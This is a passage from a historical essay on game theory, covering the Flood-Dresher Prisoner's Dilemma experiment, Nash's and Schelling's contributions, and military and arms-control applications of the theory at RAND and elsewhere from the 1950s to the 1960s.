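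Repeating the game a known number of times does not change the prediction. If round 100 is the last, both players should defect in it because no rounds follow. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they should defect in round 99 as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

| Total over 100 rounds | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium in every round | $0 | $0.50 |
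| What the two players earned | $0.40 | $0.65 |
| Cooperation in every round | $0.50 | $1.00 |

According to Insko's *Prisoner's Dilemma (Psychology)*, the row player cooperated 68 times and the column player 78 times, and both defected in only 14 rounds. Over the 100 rounds, both therefore cooperated in 60, the row player defected alone in 18, and the column player did so in 8.

Each player also kept a log of comments. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* describes how the row player at first expected both of them to defect, while the column player saw the advantage of cooperating and started to do so. After about ten rounds both were cooperating, but the row player still defected occasionally because he was unhappy that the other man earned more. The column player usually punished him in the next round, and wrote "The stinker" in his log. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98.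 The row player defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

The row player could justify some defection, because steady cooperation pays the column player twice as much as it pays him. If he had defected in one round out of five and the column player had kept cooperating, each would have averaged 0.6 cents a round. His 18 defections against a cooperating partner come close to that rate. But the column player could have replied that steady cooperation already divides the gain equally, since it gives each of them 50 cents more in total than the equilibrium does. The payoff table gives no reason to prefer either standard.

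Dresher and Flood took the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They preferred a "split-the-difference" principle. Flood's 1958 report, *Some Experimental Games*, also applies this principle to ordinary bargains such as the sale of a used car. If the seller would accept $400 and the buyer would pay $500, the price should be $450. The report covers six experiments, one of which suggested to Flood that people start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one.

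Dresher and Flood knew that a single pair of RAND employees playing for pennies couldn't settle much. But Roth says that later experimenters have often found the same pattern, with earnings well above the equilibrium and well below full cooperation. It was less clear how much people cooperate. Luce and Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if the game was repeated, but some early experimenters found too little cooperation to support this. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found more cooperation and attributed the disagreement to differences in technique between economists and psychologists.

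### The two prisoners

Albert Tucker, Nash's adviser at Princeton, named the game. He saw it on Dresher's blackboard and made up a story to go with it, which he used in a talk to psychologists at Stanford in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits him with both the title and the prison sentences. His handout of May 1950 went unpublished for thirty years, and other writers cited it in so many ways that the economist Rasmusen (2005) had to ask Lloyd Shapley where the name came from, and Shapley referred him to Tucker.

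In a common version, the police hold two men in separate cells. If both confess, each gets five years, and if neither does, each gets three. If only one confesses, he gets one year and the other gets ten. Whatever the other man does, a prisoner shortens his own sentence by confessing, from ten years to five or from three years to one. So both confess and serve five years, although they could have served three.

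The story of the two prisoners is easier to remember than the payoff table, but it leaves out most of what happened in the experiment at RAND. The prisoners choose once, so neither can punish or forgive the other. Their positions are also identical, so they have no reason to argue about who deserves more.

The story of the prisoners gives a reason why the players have only two options. The police keep the prisoners apart, which stops them from making a deal. At RAND, Dresher and Flood prevented deals by allowing no messages between the players. In both cases, someone outside the game limits the players to the two options.

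### Nash's objection

Dresher and Flood sent their results to Nash, whose theory they were testing, and Flood printed his comments in the report. Nash thought the experiment was flawed because the two men had played "one large multimove game", as he wrote, rather than a hundred separate games. Each player could reward or punish the other in later rounds, so his choice in one round affected what he could expect afterwards. This would hardly matter in a zero-sum game, because the players have nothing to offer each other.

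Nash admitted that, strictly speaking, the only equilibrium of the long game was still for both players to defect in every round. But he suggested another pair of strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects from then on. Against a partner who plays this way, a player does best by defecting only in the last round, which gains the row player half a cent and the column player one cent. Nash therefore called the pair "very nearly at equilibrium".

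If the players don't know when the game will end, the pair can be a true equilibrium. Suppose that after every round there is a probability p of another one. The expected number of later rounds is then p/(1 − p). By defecting, the column player gets 2 cents instead of 1 now, but ½ instead of 1 in every later round. He has no reason to defect if

½ × p/(1 − p) ≥ 1,

which means that p must be at least 2/3. The row player gains only ½ by defecting and loses ½ in every later round, so for him p = 1/2 is enough.

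Nash thought that a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back from the end, so he expected the players to behave roughly as if the end were unknown. He also expected "a little flurry of aggressiveness" in the last rounds. The last two rounds matched this, although he wrote after seeing the results. The earlier rounds matched his account less well, because both men went back to cooperating after being betrayed. Nash was struck by how much money they had wasted, and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

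Flood answered that he and Dresher were glad to have the comments but would not change their interpretation.

Nash was right that, by von Neumann's definitions, a hundred rounds against the same partner make one game. But the results still contradicted the equilibrium prediction, because Nash agreed that both players should always defect in the long game too, and they both defected in only 14 rounds. To explain the other 86, he had to appeal to the limits of human reasoning, which his theory did not cover. More helpfully, he suggested improving the experiment by rotating the partners and telling nobody what the others had chosen until the end, so that no player could reward or punish anyone.

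The people involved seem to have seen the experiment as at least three different games. Dresher and Flood saw a small game repeated a hundred times, while Nash saw a single very large game. The row player apparently saw a contest in which he was being cheated unless he earned as much as his partner. The experimenters could control the options, the information and the payments, but they could not make the players care only about the money. If the row player also minded being behind, the numbers in the table were not his payoffs, and the equilibrium calculated from them was not a prediction of his behavior.

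This makes the theory hard to test, but it also gives theorists an excuse, since they can explain away almost any result by supposing that the players wanted something else. To rule out that explanation, an experimenter has to measure or control what the players want.

### Bargaining by the rules

In 1952 Nash helped run an experiment himself, with Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and E. D. Nering. The Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan were sponsoring a conference on decision experiments, which met in Santa Monica so that people from RAND could take part. The paper by Kalisch and his colleagues describes a small experiment on several games with more than two players, in which the subjects took home money in proportion to their winnings.

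In some of these games the subjects did not know who their opponents were, and they could bid, accept, decline or make a counter-bid only in a few set ways. Kalisch and his colleagues explain that a theory allowing unlimited negotiation was still too difficult, so they thought it best to "restrict and severely formalize the negotiation procedure" until a meaningful theory became possible.

This is unusually direct evidence of why theorists fixed the rules. The four experimenters restricted the players' options because the mathematics could not handle more. They did not claim that people really bargain this way or that a sponsor needed the restriction. This explanation covers only this experiment, and von Neumann may have had other reasons in 1928. But Nash was one of the four, and McKinsey had objected that real bargaining was too varied for Nash's way of modelling negotiations. Here Nash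 and his colleagues met that objection by limiting what the players could do.

There is a good argument for this, since free bargaining cannot test a theory that makes no definite prediction about it. Roth considers it a strength of the experiment that the theories made unambiguous predictions about the games. But success in such a test provides little evidence about how people behave when they can talk, walk out or propose something new. In any case, the results gave the theories only mixed support.

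Kalisch and his colleagues ended by advising later experimenters not to keep the same players together, because players tend to treat a series of games as a single, more complicated one. Nash had made the same objection to Dresher and Flood, and Kalisch and his colleagues had now seen the problem for themselves. They also recommended avoiding symmetrical games. When all the players are in the same position, an equal split is obviously fair, and the subjects may agree on it instead of competing.

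The second piece of advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Dresher and Flood's game was asymmetrical, but the players still cared about fairness, even though they had no obvious standard to agree on.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained equal splits differently. He thought that people who need to agree look for an answer that stands out. In 1957 he reported asking people to imagine that they were one of three players, A, B and C, who each had to write down the three letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first would get $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Otherwise nobody would get anything. Of the 40 people he asked, 33 wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 who had the letter C and would get the least from that order. Alphabetical order can explain this agreement on an unequal split, whereas fairness can't.

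No money changed hands, and Schelling called his sample unscientific. Still, the result is a problem for a theory in which the names of the options make no difference. An experimenter who calls the players Red, Green and Blue may well get a different result, even though these names do not change the rules as von Neumann defined them.

Milnor was disappointed with the 1952 results. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, which says that Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction, although he remained a consultant to RAND for another decade. After Nash won the Nobel Prize in 1994, Milnor wrote that the theory assumes rational players who understand the precise rules and know exactly what everyone else wants. "Clearly, this is seldom completely true," he added. He thought the players' psychology and the way they interact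 might matter too much for any simple mathematical theory to give a complete answer.

### Players who do not know the game

Flood had meanwhile begun to study players who start out without this knowledge. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, Flood (1952) writes that real situations are usually much too complicated to formulate as a game, even in principle. He therefore supposed that a player knows only how many options he has and the most he can win in a round. The player has to learn everything else from his own choices and winnings.

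Flood used a mathematical rat, the "stat-rat", as a standard of comparison. It chose at random, and its probabilities changed with experience according to a model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had fitted to data from real rats. When an option paid off, about a tenth of each other option's probability shifted to it. The stat-rat could also make no choice, which Flood called "thinking".

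In one test the stat-rat had nine options, each with a fixed chance of winning. In nine of ten runs it had settled on the best option after 200 trials, and in the other it got stuck on a very poor one. Two human experts in decision theory played another game of this kind. One settled on the best option for good after 133 plays and the other after 204. Flood credited them with winning 71.9 and 71.5 per cent of 1,000 plays, counting expected winnings for the plays after each had settled.

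He also tried Morra, in which each player shows one, two or three fingers and guesses how many the other will show. The opponent always made the same choice. The subjects did not know this, but they knew that each player had nine options and that the opponent was not following game theory's solution. A mathematician found his best option after 32 plays and used the rest of his 67 plays to make sure. A subject with no knowledge of game theory won 57 per cent of 372 plays.

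These figures come from so few subjects that they are closer to anecdotes than to measurements. Flood called the paper "very preliminary" and already doubted that a model like the stat-rat could describe human learning. He was most interested in opponents who also learn, a case he considered entirely outside the formal theory of the time, but he had hardly begun to test it.

Flood's players don't need to know the payoffs in advance, which relaxes one part of the fixed-rules assumption. But they still need a fixed list of options, and in Bateson's terms they are capable only of Learning I. Flood wrote that a person or an animal somehow reduces its possibilities to the few among which it feels it must choose, and that this "recognized field of choices" corresponds to the strategy set. If so, two people in the same position may have different lists. Flood did not pursue the idea, and in his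 experiments he gave every subject the list.

In a companion series of pilot experiments, described in *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment*, Flood studied people who believed that the situation was changing when it was constant. They seemed to choose the poorer options more often. This makes sense if a poor option might become a good one, because a player who is unsure whether the rules are fixed has a reason to keep checking even after he has found the best option.

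Shubik gave a class of Yale seniors six simple games without telling them all the rules. *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules* (1962) compares the results with four solution concepts and finds that they seem to favour the non-cooperative equilibrium.

The two men at RAND had the payoff table and departed from the equilibrium, whereas students who knew less came closer to it. This may be because a player has to know what his partner wants before he can offer a deal that suits them both. Roth describes an experiment by Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker, published in 1960, that supports this explanation. Pairs of subjects bargained over a price and a quantity. In some pairs each subject knew only his own profits, in others one subject knew both sides' profits, and in others both did. The more they knew, the more often they chose the quantity that maximized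 their joint profit and a price that divided it equally.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the games, the subjects and the stakes all differed. When Siegel and Fouraker increased the money subjects lost by missing the best quantity, subjects missed it less often, so subjects in earlier experiments may have made some of their odd choices because those choices cost them little. A single class of students is also a narrow basis for choosing among four theories.

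Shubik's students could suspect that there was a rule they had not heard of, and he could have told them what it was. The row player who meets an unlisted third column is in a worse position if the modeller has not thought of that column either. To study that case, an experimenter would have to let the subjects invent their own options, which the 1952 restrictions were meant to prevent.

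## What the armed forces did with the theory, 1954 to 1968

A few officers wondered whether game theory could improve military decisions. One was Colonel Oliver Haywood, who worked on the question as a student at the Air War College in 1950. In *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954), he applied the theory to two battles of the Second World War and found that American doctrine already resembled it.

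### The convoy in the Bismarck Sea

American doctrine required a commander to choose the course of action with the best prospects given everything the enemy was able to do, rather than what he guessed the enemy intended. In a five-step process called the estimate of the situation, he stated his mission, listed the courses of action open to both sides, set each of his own against each of the enemy's, compared the results and decided. The third and fourth steps are much the same as filling in a payoff table and reading it.

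Haywood's best-known example is a Japanese convoy that sailed from Rabaul to Lae, in New Guinea, in early 1943. It could pass north of the island of New Britain, where the weather was bad, or south of it, where the sky was clearer. The voyage took three days either way. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the area, had to decide where to concentrate his search planes. The table shows how many days of bombing he could expect.

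| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 | 2 |
| Search south | 1 | 3 |

Kenney can count on two days of bombing if he searches in the north, but only one if he searches in the south. The Japanese face at most two days if they sail north and might face three if they sail south. Both cautious choices lead to the same result, two days, so neither side needs to choose at random. In the actual battle, Kenney searched in the north, the convoy took the northern route, and his planes destroyed almost all of it.

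A commander who follows the doctrine picks the course whose worst result is best. That is the right choice in this game, but when the two cautious figures differ, as they do in the first game of this history, a random mixture does better. The estimate of the situation had no step for choosing a course at random. Haywood called the doctrine conservative, and he wanted to use game theory to analyse what a commander risks by departing from it.

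Haywood could not tell his readers about Allied codebreaking, which remained secret for decades. According to Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, the Americans knew the convoy's starting point, destination and timing from radio intercepts, but not its route. After such facts had come out, Ravid (1990) reexamined Haywood's paper in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* and argued that they affect its core.

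Haywood's arithmetic still holds. Even if Kenney had known the route, he would have got two days of bombing in the north and three in the south, so the Japanese would still have done best to sail north. But Haywood was also comparing his table with a decision real commanders had made, so it matters what they knew. Kenney had his staff study the routes Japanese ships usually took, and they found that the route to Lae was a regular one. This was a forecast of what the enemy would do, which the doctrine discouraged. The Japanese presumably did not know that the Allies were reading their signals, so the two sides were not working from the same table.

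Measuring the payoffs in days of bombing also leaves out how much damage each day could do. Kenney's crews had adopted a British technique in which a plane flies low and skips its bomb across the water into the side of a ship. They had practised constantly and rehearsed in the harbour at Port Moresby. A planner at Rabaul who expected high-altitude bombing might well have accepted two days of it. If he had known about the new method, he might have kept the convoy in port, an option that Haywood's table does not include.

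Days of bombing were easy to count, but in most battles a commander has to weigh ground, time, equipment and lives against one another. Haywood needed Weaver's earlier measure, military worth, to put them on one scale. Half a century later, Cantwell (2003) found in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* that the Army still had no official method for calculating it. Cantwell, a lieutenant colonel, proposed a ten-step method and tried it on the German victory at Tannenberg in 1914. The Army had meanwhile expanded its decision process from five steps to seven, but only by adding steps for receiving the mission and writing the orders.

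### What RAND's analysts claimed for the theory

RAND's analysts claimed less for game theory than its reputation suggests. In *Game Theory*, a draft chapter for a book on military planning, Kahn and Mann (1957) write that most of the games studied by then have little quantitative value for predicting or guiding what people do. They recommend the theory for its insights and its vocabulary, which they consider clearer than that of the social sciences. They also want readers to learn what mathematics cannot yet do, "so that our ambitions will be curbed."

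One of their examples shows how much the choice of payoffs matters. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins $2 if both show heads, breaks even if both show tails and loses $1 if they differ. His best mixture is to show heads one time in four, which costs him 25 cents a round on average. If each player instead starts with $2 and they play until one is bankrupt, both keeping to their old mixtures, the row player goes bankrupt in about 82 per cent of games.

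A clever opponent can do better than that by showing tails almost every time. The row player then has to show tails as well, just to break even. Once in a while the opponent switches to heads, and the row player loses a dollar unless he switches in the same round. The row player has practically no chance of bankrupting such an opponent. The options and payoffs are the same as before, but the old solution is bad advice because the players' goals have changed. A general who wants to win a war, and not just a favourable exchange of losses in each battle, may face the same problem.

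Kahn and Mann also defend mixed strategies for decisions that a commander makes only once. They imagine an instructor at a war college whose lectures the enemy can read. If he teaches every student to fire at the same moment in a silent duel, the enemy will know when to fire first. He has to teach them to choose the moment at random, even if each of them will fight only one duel.

In *Games and Simulations*, a talk given in January 1964, Norman Dalkey of RAND recalled a large early effort there, encouraged by the idea of a strategy so safe that one could announce it to the enemy (Dalkey 1964). The enthusiasm soon faded, and military applications "died down to a trickle," for two reasons. First, any game in which both sides could attack and defend looked hopeless to compute, even with the best computers. Second, most wars, and nuclear war above all, are not zero-sum, because both sides can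 lose disastrously. The available theory for such games usually required some cooperation, which seemed out of place in a war.

Dalkey was arguing that the theory deserved a second look, so he had no reason to exaggerate its failure. He thought it still worked for tactical problems, such as the timing of missile launches, but even there he regarded its results as hypotheses. Real battles were too rare to test them and manoeuvres were too ambiguous, so he proposed checking them against detailed simulations, though he warned that simulations also differed from reality.

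The Air Force found one result very useful. In a chapter of *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), Melvin Dresher quotes a talk that Clayton Thomas, an Air Force analyst, gave at a NATO conference in 1964. Thomas said that game theory had been applied and had helped, mainly with tactics, and he denied that its applications had been "very dangerous to sound defense planning". He singled out the principle of "no soft spots" for allocating defences, under which every defended target should be worth the same to an attacker and any undefended target should be worth less.

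Suppose an attacker will strike one of three cities, worth 8, 6 and 2 points to him, and each defensive battery at a city lowers his expected gain there by 1. If a defender with six batteries puts two at each city, the attacker can expect 6 points from the first. If the defender puts four at the first city and two at the second, the attacker can expect 4 points from either of them and only 2 from the third. Moving any one battery from this arrangement would raise the attacker's best expected gain above 4.

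Thomas says that key Air Force staff used this idea for several years to allocate defences and compare weapons. He worked for the Air Force and may have overstated how much it used the idea, but his claim is plausible because a planner can apply the idea without solving a game. The planner still has to know what the attacker considers valuable.

### Fighting an air campaign on paper

RAND's tactical air war game was a more ambitious attempt at realism. Each side splits its planes among attack, defence and ground support, and the payoff is how much more support one army receives than the other over the whole campaign. RAND's analysts first played a version of it on an analogue computer. They then ran a large sample of strategies for both sides on an IBM 701 and picked out the good ones by inspection. They solved the game mathematically only after simplifying it.

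A simplified example shows the main trade-off. Suppose a plane that attacks an airfield destroys a quarter of an enemy plane on average, and each surviving enemy plane flies once a day to support its troops. If n days remain after today, the attack prevents n/4 enemy support flights on average, while supporting one's own troops adds one flight today. Attacking airfields is therefore better if more than four days remain after today. On the last day, an attack achieves nothing because the destroyed planes would not have flown again, so both sides should use all their planes to support their troops.

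This advice depends on knowing which day is the last. Dresher lists this among the model's limitations and points out that the length of a real campaign may depend on the tactics used in it. The model also assumes that every plane can do all three jobs equally well, that an attack on an airfield is just as effective if nobody defends it, and that a target keeps the same value throughout. It cannot represent a front line suddenly reaching an important place. Dresher's remedy was to build several models, each covering some of these features.

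In his preface to the Soviet edition of Dresher's textbook, S. Golubev-Novozhilov defended this kind of simplification. He warned readers that the games were only rough approximations to war, but thought that those who understood them could go on to build more complicated ones.

### Bases, budgets and bombs

RAND did not produce its most influential strategic work by solving games. Quade and Boucher devote only one of their 22 chapters to mathematical models of conflict. They call *systems analysis*, which compares whole future weapon systems by cost and effect, the most powerful approach available. A wartime analyst might have asked which bomber formation would destroy a given target with the fewest planes lost, while a systems analyst had to compare forces not yet built, for a war that might start ten years later.

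The standard example is a study of strategic air bases that Albert Wohlstetter led in the early 1950s. *Analysis for military decisions* (Quade, 2000), a reprint of lectures published in 1964, includes it as a case history. The Air Force planned to operate its bombers in wartime from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, which shortened the flight to the target but put the bombers within easy reach of a surprise attack. Wohlstetter's group compared several basing systems and recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

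The study accounted for enemy attacks but did not need a minimax strategy. A base that is easy to destroy is a bad choice against many possible attacks, and the analysts could show this by trying a few of them. They also had to find good alternatives. Quade divides an analysis into formulation, search, evaluation and interpretation, and the search includes looking for new courses of action. The mathematics of a game begins only after the courses of action have been listed. The need to find new ones is a better reason for preferring systems analysis than the shortage of computing power, because no computer could have selected a basing system that was missing from its list.

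Systems analysts could also make bad choices, especially about what to count. *Nominal Science without Data* (Vahrenkamp 2019) recounts that the Air Force rejected a RAND plan for bombing the Soviet Union because it would have put most of the pilots at risk.

Payoffs were hardest to choose for nuclear war. Dalkey gives a table analysts had used to think about it, in which each side aims either at the other's weapons or at its cities and industry. Each entry lists Blue's result first.

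| | Red attacks weapons | Red attacks cities |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks weapons | even, even | disaster, win |
| Blue attacks cities | win, disaster | disaster, disaster |

Attacking cities is never worse for either side and is sometimes better, so both attack cities and both are destroyed. Some analysts concluded from this that nuclear war was irrational and therefore unlikely. Others concluded that a nuclear war would certainly destroy both sides.

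Dalkey changed the payoffs by assuming that each side would trade damage to itself for damage to the enemy, but would demand a better and better rate as its own losses approached a disastrous level. He also let each side divide its forces between the two kinds of target. His symmetrical example has an equilibrium in which each side aims 37.5 per cent of its forces at the other's weapons and neither suffers disastrous damage. This is a Nash equilibrium, so it requires no cooperation.

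Dalkey chose the payoffs himself and called them "probably" a vast oversimplification of what nations want in a nuclear war. His group was building a similar but more detailed war game that included bombers, missiles and the timing of attacks. In early tests the computer compared 160 strategies for each side, about 25,000 combinations, and discarded every strategy that another matched or beat against all the opponent's strategies. This took two minutes and never left more than six strategies on either side. Computers could by then handle a game of this size, but they could not help set payoffs such as the value of a city.

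### A question from the disarmers

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, established in 1961, employed about ten young game theorists as consultants in the second half of the decade, including John Harsanyi, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. Harsanyi later recalled that arms talks were difficult because each side knew its own position well but the other's badly. He had worked on this kind of problem before he joined the group, writing since at least 1962 about bargainers who do not know each other's preferences. While he was a member, he found a simpler method, which turns such ignorance into uncertainty about a chance move.

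Aumann and Maschler studied repeated games between an informed player and an uninformed one. Suppose two players use the same payoff table for many rounds, and that it is equally likely to be table A or table B. Only the row player knows which one it is. In table A, he wins 1 if the players choose row 1 and column 1. In table B, he wins 1 if they choose row 2 and column 2. He wins nothing otherwise. The column player pays whatever the row player wins, but sees only the choices, not the payments.

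In a single round the row player should use what he knows, playing row 1 in table A and row 2 in table B. He then wins half the time, whichever column his opponent picks. If he does the same in a long series, his first choice reveals which table is in play. The column player then picks the column that pays nothing, and the row player wins nothing from the second round on. If he ignores what he knows and tosses a coin every round, he averages 1/4. Aumann and Maschler proved that he can do no better in the long run, so he should never use his knowledge in a long series of this game.

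In other games, the player with secret information should reveal all of it or only part, and the theorem covers these cases too. The agency was interested in negotiators with secret stockpiles, but Allied codebreakers had faced the same problem in 1943. If an air force sank every convoy mentioned in decoded messages, the enemy would soon realize its code had been broken and change it.

The sponsor's influence on the mathematics is clearer here than in most of the work at RAND and Princeton. The agency needed to understand repeated dealings between parties who hide things from each other, and Aumann and Maschler developed a theory of such dealings. In their theory, however, the players know both tables, and the column player is unsure only which one applies. This case does not show that military money had the same effect elsewhere.

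### The historians' dispute

Vahrenkamp thinks the military uses of game theory were mostly for show. He calls application "only decoration" and describes a process of "abstractification", in which mathematicians took a social or military situation, removed nearly everything from it and never returned to the real world for data. His evidence includes a pair of payoff tables from a 1946 *New York Times* article, whose numbers did not come from any real business. Dalkey's trickle supports his view, but the "no soft spots" principle does not, unless Thomas was badly mistaken about his own office. The arms control contract does not support it either, because there the practical problem changed the theory.

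Mirowski and the political theorist S. M. Amadae see much more military influence. In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, Amadae (2018) argues that the Cold War replaced human reason with a kind of calculation that a machine could do without understanding. She quotes Mirowski on how readily people have come to believe that the mind is a machine. She thinks such a theory suited military command, which needed orders that someone could carry out without thinking, and that it led strategists to prepare to fight and win a nuclear war. She doubts that economists would have adopted it if the armed forces had not supported it first.

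Some of this evidence is strong. Military sponsors paid for the work on duels and linear programming, and in 1964 Dalkey, a RAND analyst, used a game-theoretic equilibrium to argue for aiming at weapons as well as cities. But he chose his payoffs because the old ones gave no guidance if deterrence failed, so the strategic need may have shaped his game at least as much as the reverse. The idea of a complete plan that anyone could carry out without judgement also dates from von Neumann's 1928 paper on parlour games. Amadae therefore makes a better case about how this idea was used in the Cold War than about where it came from.

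Her claim about economists is harder to test, because it concerns what would have happened without the armed forces. She says economists took up game theory in the 1980s, some thirty years after the Navy and the Air Force began paying for it. Military support may have sustained the field until then, but it can't by itself explain why economists took it up when they did.

Vahrenkamp and Amadae can't both be entirely right, since a theory that nobody applied could hardly have governed nuclear strategy through its theorems, though it could have done so through its vocabulary. Kahn and Mann valued the theory for its vocabulary in 1957, and John Williams of RAND had written in 1954 that its greatest contribution so far was probably the general orientation it gave to people with overcomplicated problems. Erickson similarly describes a common language that its users could adapt to their own purposes.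 An article in American Heritage likewise attributes RAND's nuclear doctrine largely to the atmosphere at RAND, where people spent their days talking and passing memos around.

This account fits what RAND's analysts wrote at the time better than the other two, but it is harder to refute. Almost any use of the words "strategy" and "payoff" would count as evidence for it, even though people can adopt a vocabulary without changing their decisions.

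Von Neumann thought that nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and that the United States should attack first. The economist Alexander Field traces this advice to game theory, arguing that von Neumann saw the conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018), the political scientist Frank Zagare accepts that von Neumann gave the advice but finds Field's explanation speculative. He cites William Poundstone, who thought it unlikely that anyone saw the conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma around 1950 and more plausible that von Neumann pictured a zero-sum game.

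Zagare also shows that von Neumann's advice to strike first doesn't follow from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides attack whether they choose at the same time or one chooses after seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so going first gives no advantage. It does in some other games, such as chicken, where the side that commits itself first can force the other to give way. To derive a first strike from game theory, von Neumann would have needed a different game, in which attacking first had a higher payoff than attacking second.

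## Attempts to let the rules vary, from 1957 on

Luce and Raiffa expanded their 1954 survey into a textbook, *Games and Decisions* (1957). In it they state the assumption that each player knows the whole game tree, including every option and chance event, and every player's payoffs. They call this a serious idealisation that real situations rarely meet, and they give three reasons for using it anyway.

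One defense of the assumption is that a person can use the theory to work out what he ought to find out. Another is that the assumption looks less severe when the game is written as a table of strategies instead of a tree. The second defense is not very convincing, because every column of the table is a complete plan, and a player with columns missing is no better off than one with branches missing. They also hope that someone can weaken the assumption, and they describe a model in which players can misjudge each other's payoffs but still know everything the others can do.

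After 1957 theorists weakened the assumption in two ways. Some studied players who change the game before they play it, and others studied players who do not know exactly which game they are playing.

### Burning the boats

Thomas Schelling, the economist who had asked people to put A, B and C in order, studied players who change the game. In a 1958 article that he called a prospectus for a reorientation of game theory, and in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he turned from zero-sum games to conflicts in which both sides could also lose together. In such a conflict, a player can make a *strategic move*, an action taken beforehand that changes what the other side expects of him and therefore what it does.

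Suppose an army lands on an island, and the islanders either yield or resist. If they resist, the invader can fight or sail home. In each pair of payoffs, the invader's is listed first.

| | Islanders yield | Islanders resist |
|---|---|---|
| Fight if they resist | 3, −1 | −1, −3 |
| Sail home if they resist | 3, −1 | 0, 2 |

The invader wants the islanders to believe he will fight, because they would then yield. But once they have resisted, he loses 1 by fighting and nothing by sailing home. The islanders can work this out, so they resist and he goes home with 0. If he burns his boats on the beach, he can no longer sail home, and the second row disappears. The islanders must then choose between −1 and −3, so they yield, and he gets 3 instead of 0. He gains by destroying one of his own options, much as the borrower gains if he cannot keep the lender's money.

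Nash's definition does not explain why the boats matter. With the boats intact, the table has one equilibrium in which the islanders resist and the invader sails home, and another in which he plans to fight and they yield. In the second, the threat does not lower his payoff because he never has to carry it out. Reinhard Selten excluded equilibria of the second kind in 1965 by requiring the players' plans to be in equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own, including parts they do not expect to reach.

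The islanders also have to see the fire. If they miss it, they will resist, and there will be a battle that neither side wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example from Shakespeare's *Henry V* in which the audience is the commander's own army. At Agincourt, Henry fears that his French prisoners will free themselves, so he has them killed in full view of the enemy. His soldiers see the killing and see that the French have seen it, so they can no longer count on surrendering safely if they lose.

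Burning the boats commits the invader whatever the islanders do, while a threat or a promise commits a player to a certain response to what the other player does. Suppose one of Tucker's two prisoners could bind himself to do whatever the other does. The other prisoner would then get three years for silence and five for confessing, so he would keep silent, and both would serve three. If the first prisoner instead committed himself unconditionally to silence, the other would confess and serve one year while he served ten. Schelling noticed that a player has to keep a promise that works but does not have to carry out a threat that works.

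The prisoners need a way to make their agreement binding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperative game theory allows players to make binding agreements, such as contracts that a court will enforce, and non-cooperative theory does not. Schelling's players have no court, so they look for other ways to commit themselves, such as burning their boats so that they cannot retreat or sending a negotiator who has no authority to make concessions.

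### A larger game

Game theorists have a standard reply to this, which is to make burning the boats a move in the game. The invader first burns or keeps his boats. The islanders see what he has done and decide whether to resist, and if he still has boats, he then decides whether to fight. If the boats are gone, the islanders yield and the invader gets 3. If the boats are intact, the islanders resist and he gets 0, so he burns them. The same device turned a vote on the stakes into a move, and Nash proposed it for negotiations.

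The reply is correct, but it makes the theorist's job harder. The grid grows from 4 cells to 12, because the islanders can now respond differently to burnt boats and intact ones. The larger grid is manageable, but the greater problem is that the theorist now needs a complete list of strategic moves as well as ordinary ones.

Suppose the islanders can withdraw their lookouts and let the invader know it. An invader who burns his boats unseen gains nothing and risks a battle he cannot escape, so he has good reason to keep them. The islanders can then resist, and his payoff returns to 0. A theorist who left out the lookouts could solve his game correctly and still predict the wrong result. He can add the lookouts, but the invader may then find a way to get the news to the island, and the theorist would have to include that option too.

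The reply is also hard to refute, because once somebody has burned his boats, a theorist can always write down a game in which burning them was an option. Such a game explains what happened, but an adviser needs to know the possible moves before the landing.

Schelling doubted that formal analysis was sufficient. He argued that nobody can deduce what understandings the players of a real game will reach, any more than anyone can prove by logic that a joke is funny.

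In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), Nigel Howard tried to enlarge games systematically into what he called *metagames*. In his treatment of the two prisoners, prisoner B chooses among four policies for responding to A. He can always keep silent, always confess, copy A or do the opposite of A. Prisoner A then chooses a response to each policy, which gives him 2⁴ = 16 plans. One plan is to keep silent if B's policy is to copy him, and to confess otherwise.

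If A adopts this plan, B serves three years by copying him, five by always confessing and ten with either of the other policies. B therefore does best to copy A, and A in turn prefers silence because he then serves three years instead of five. Silence on both sides is thus an equilibrium of the metagame, though not of the original game. Howard also showed that, for two players, adding further layers of responses to responses does not make any more outcomes stable.

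But B can copy A only if he learns A's choice before making his own, and the police keep the two men in separate cells. If the metagame describes prisoners who can watch each other, it is a different game. If it describes what the prisoners imagine about each other, they still need a reason to rely on what they imagine. In either case, Howard builds all 16 plans out of silence and confession, so the metagame, like the original game, leaves out any other action, such as digging a tunnel to escape.

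### Morgenstern at Toulon

In the summer of 1964 Oskar Morgenstern answered game theory's critics in a talk to NATO experts at Toulon. Princeton University's list of research papers dates the written version, *On Some Criticisms of Game Theory*, to September. Bazalgette, Boisset and Langlois-Berthelot (2023) write in *Game theory: An appropriate tool for strategic analysis?* that critics mainly thought the theory too simple for the complex situations strategy deals with. They add that Morgenstern and von Neumann both clearly recognised that the theory simplifies.

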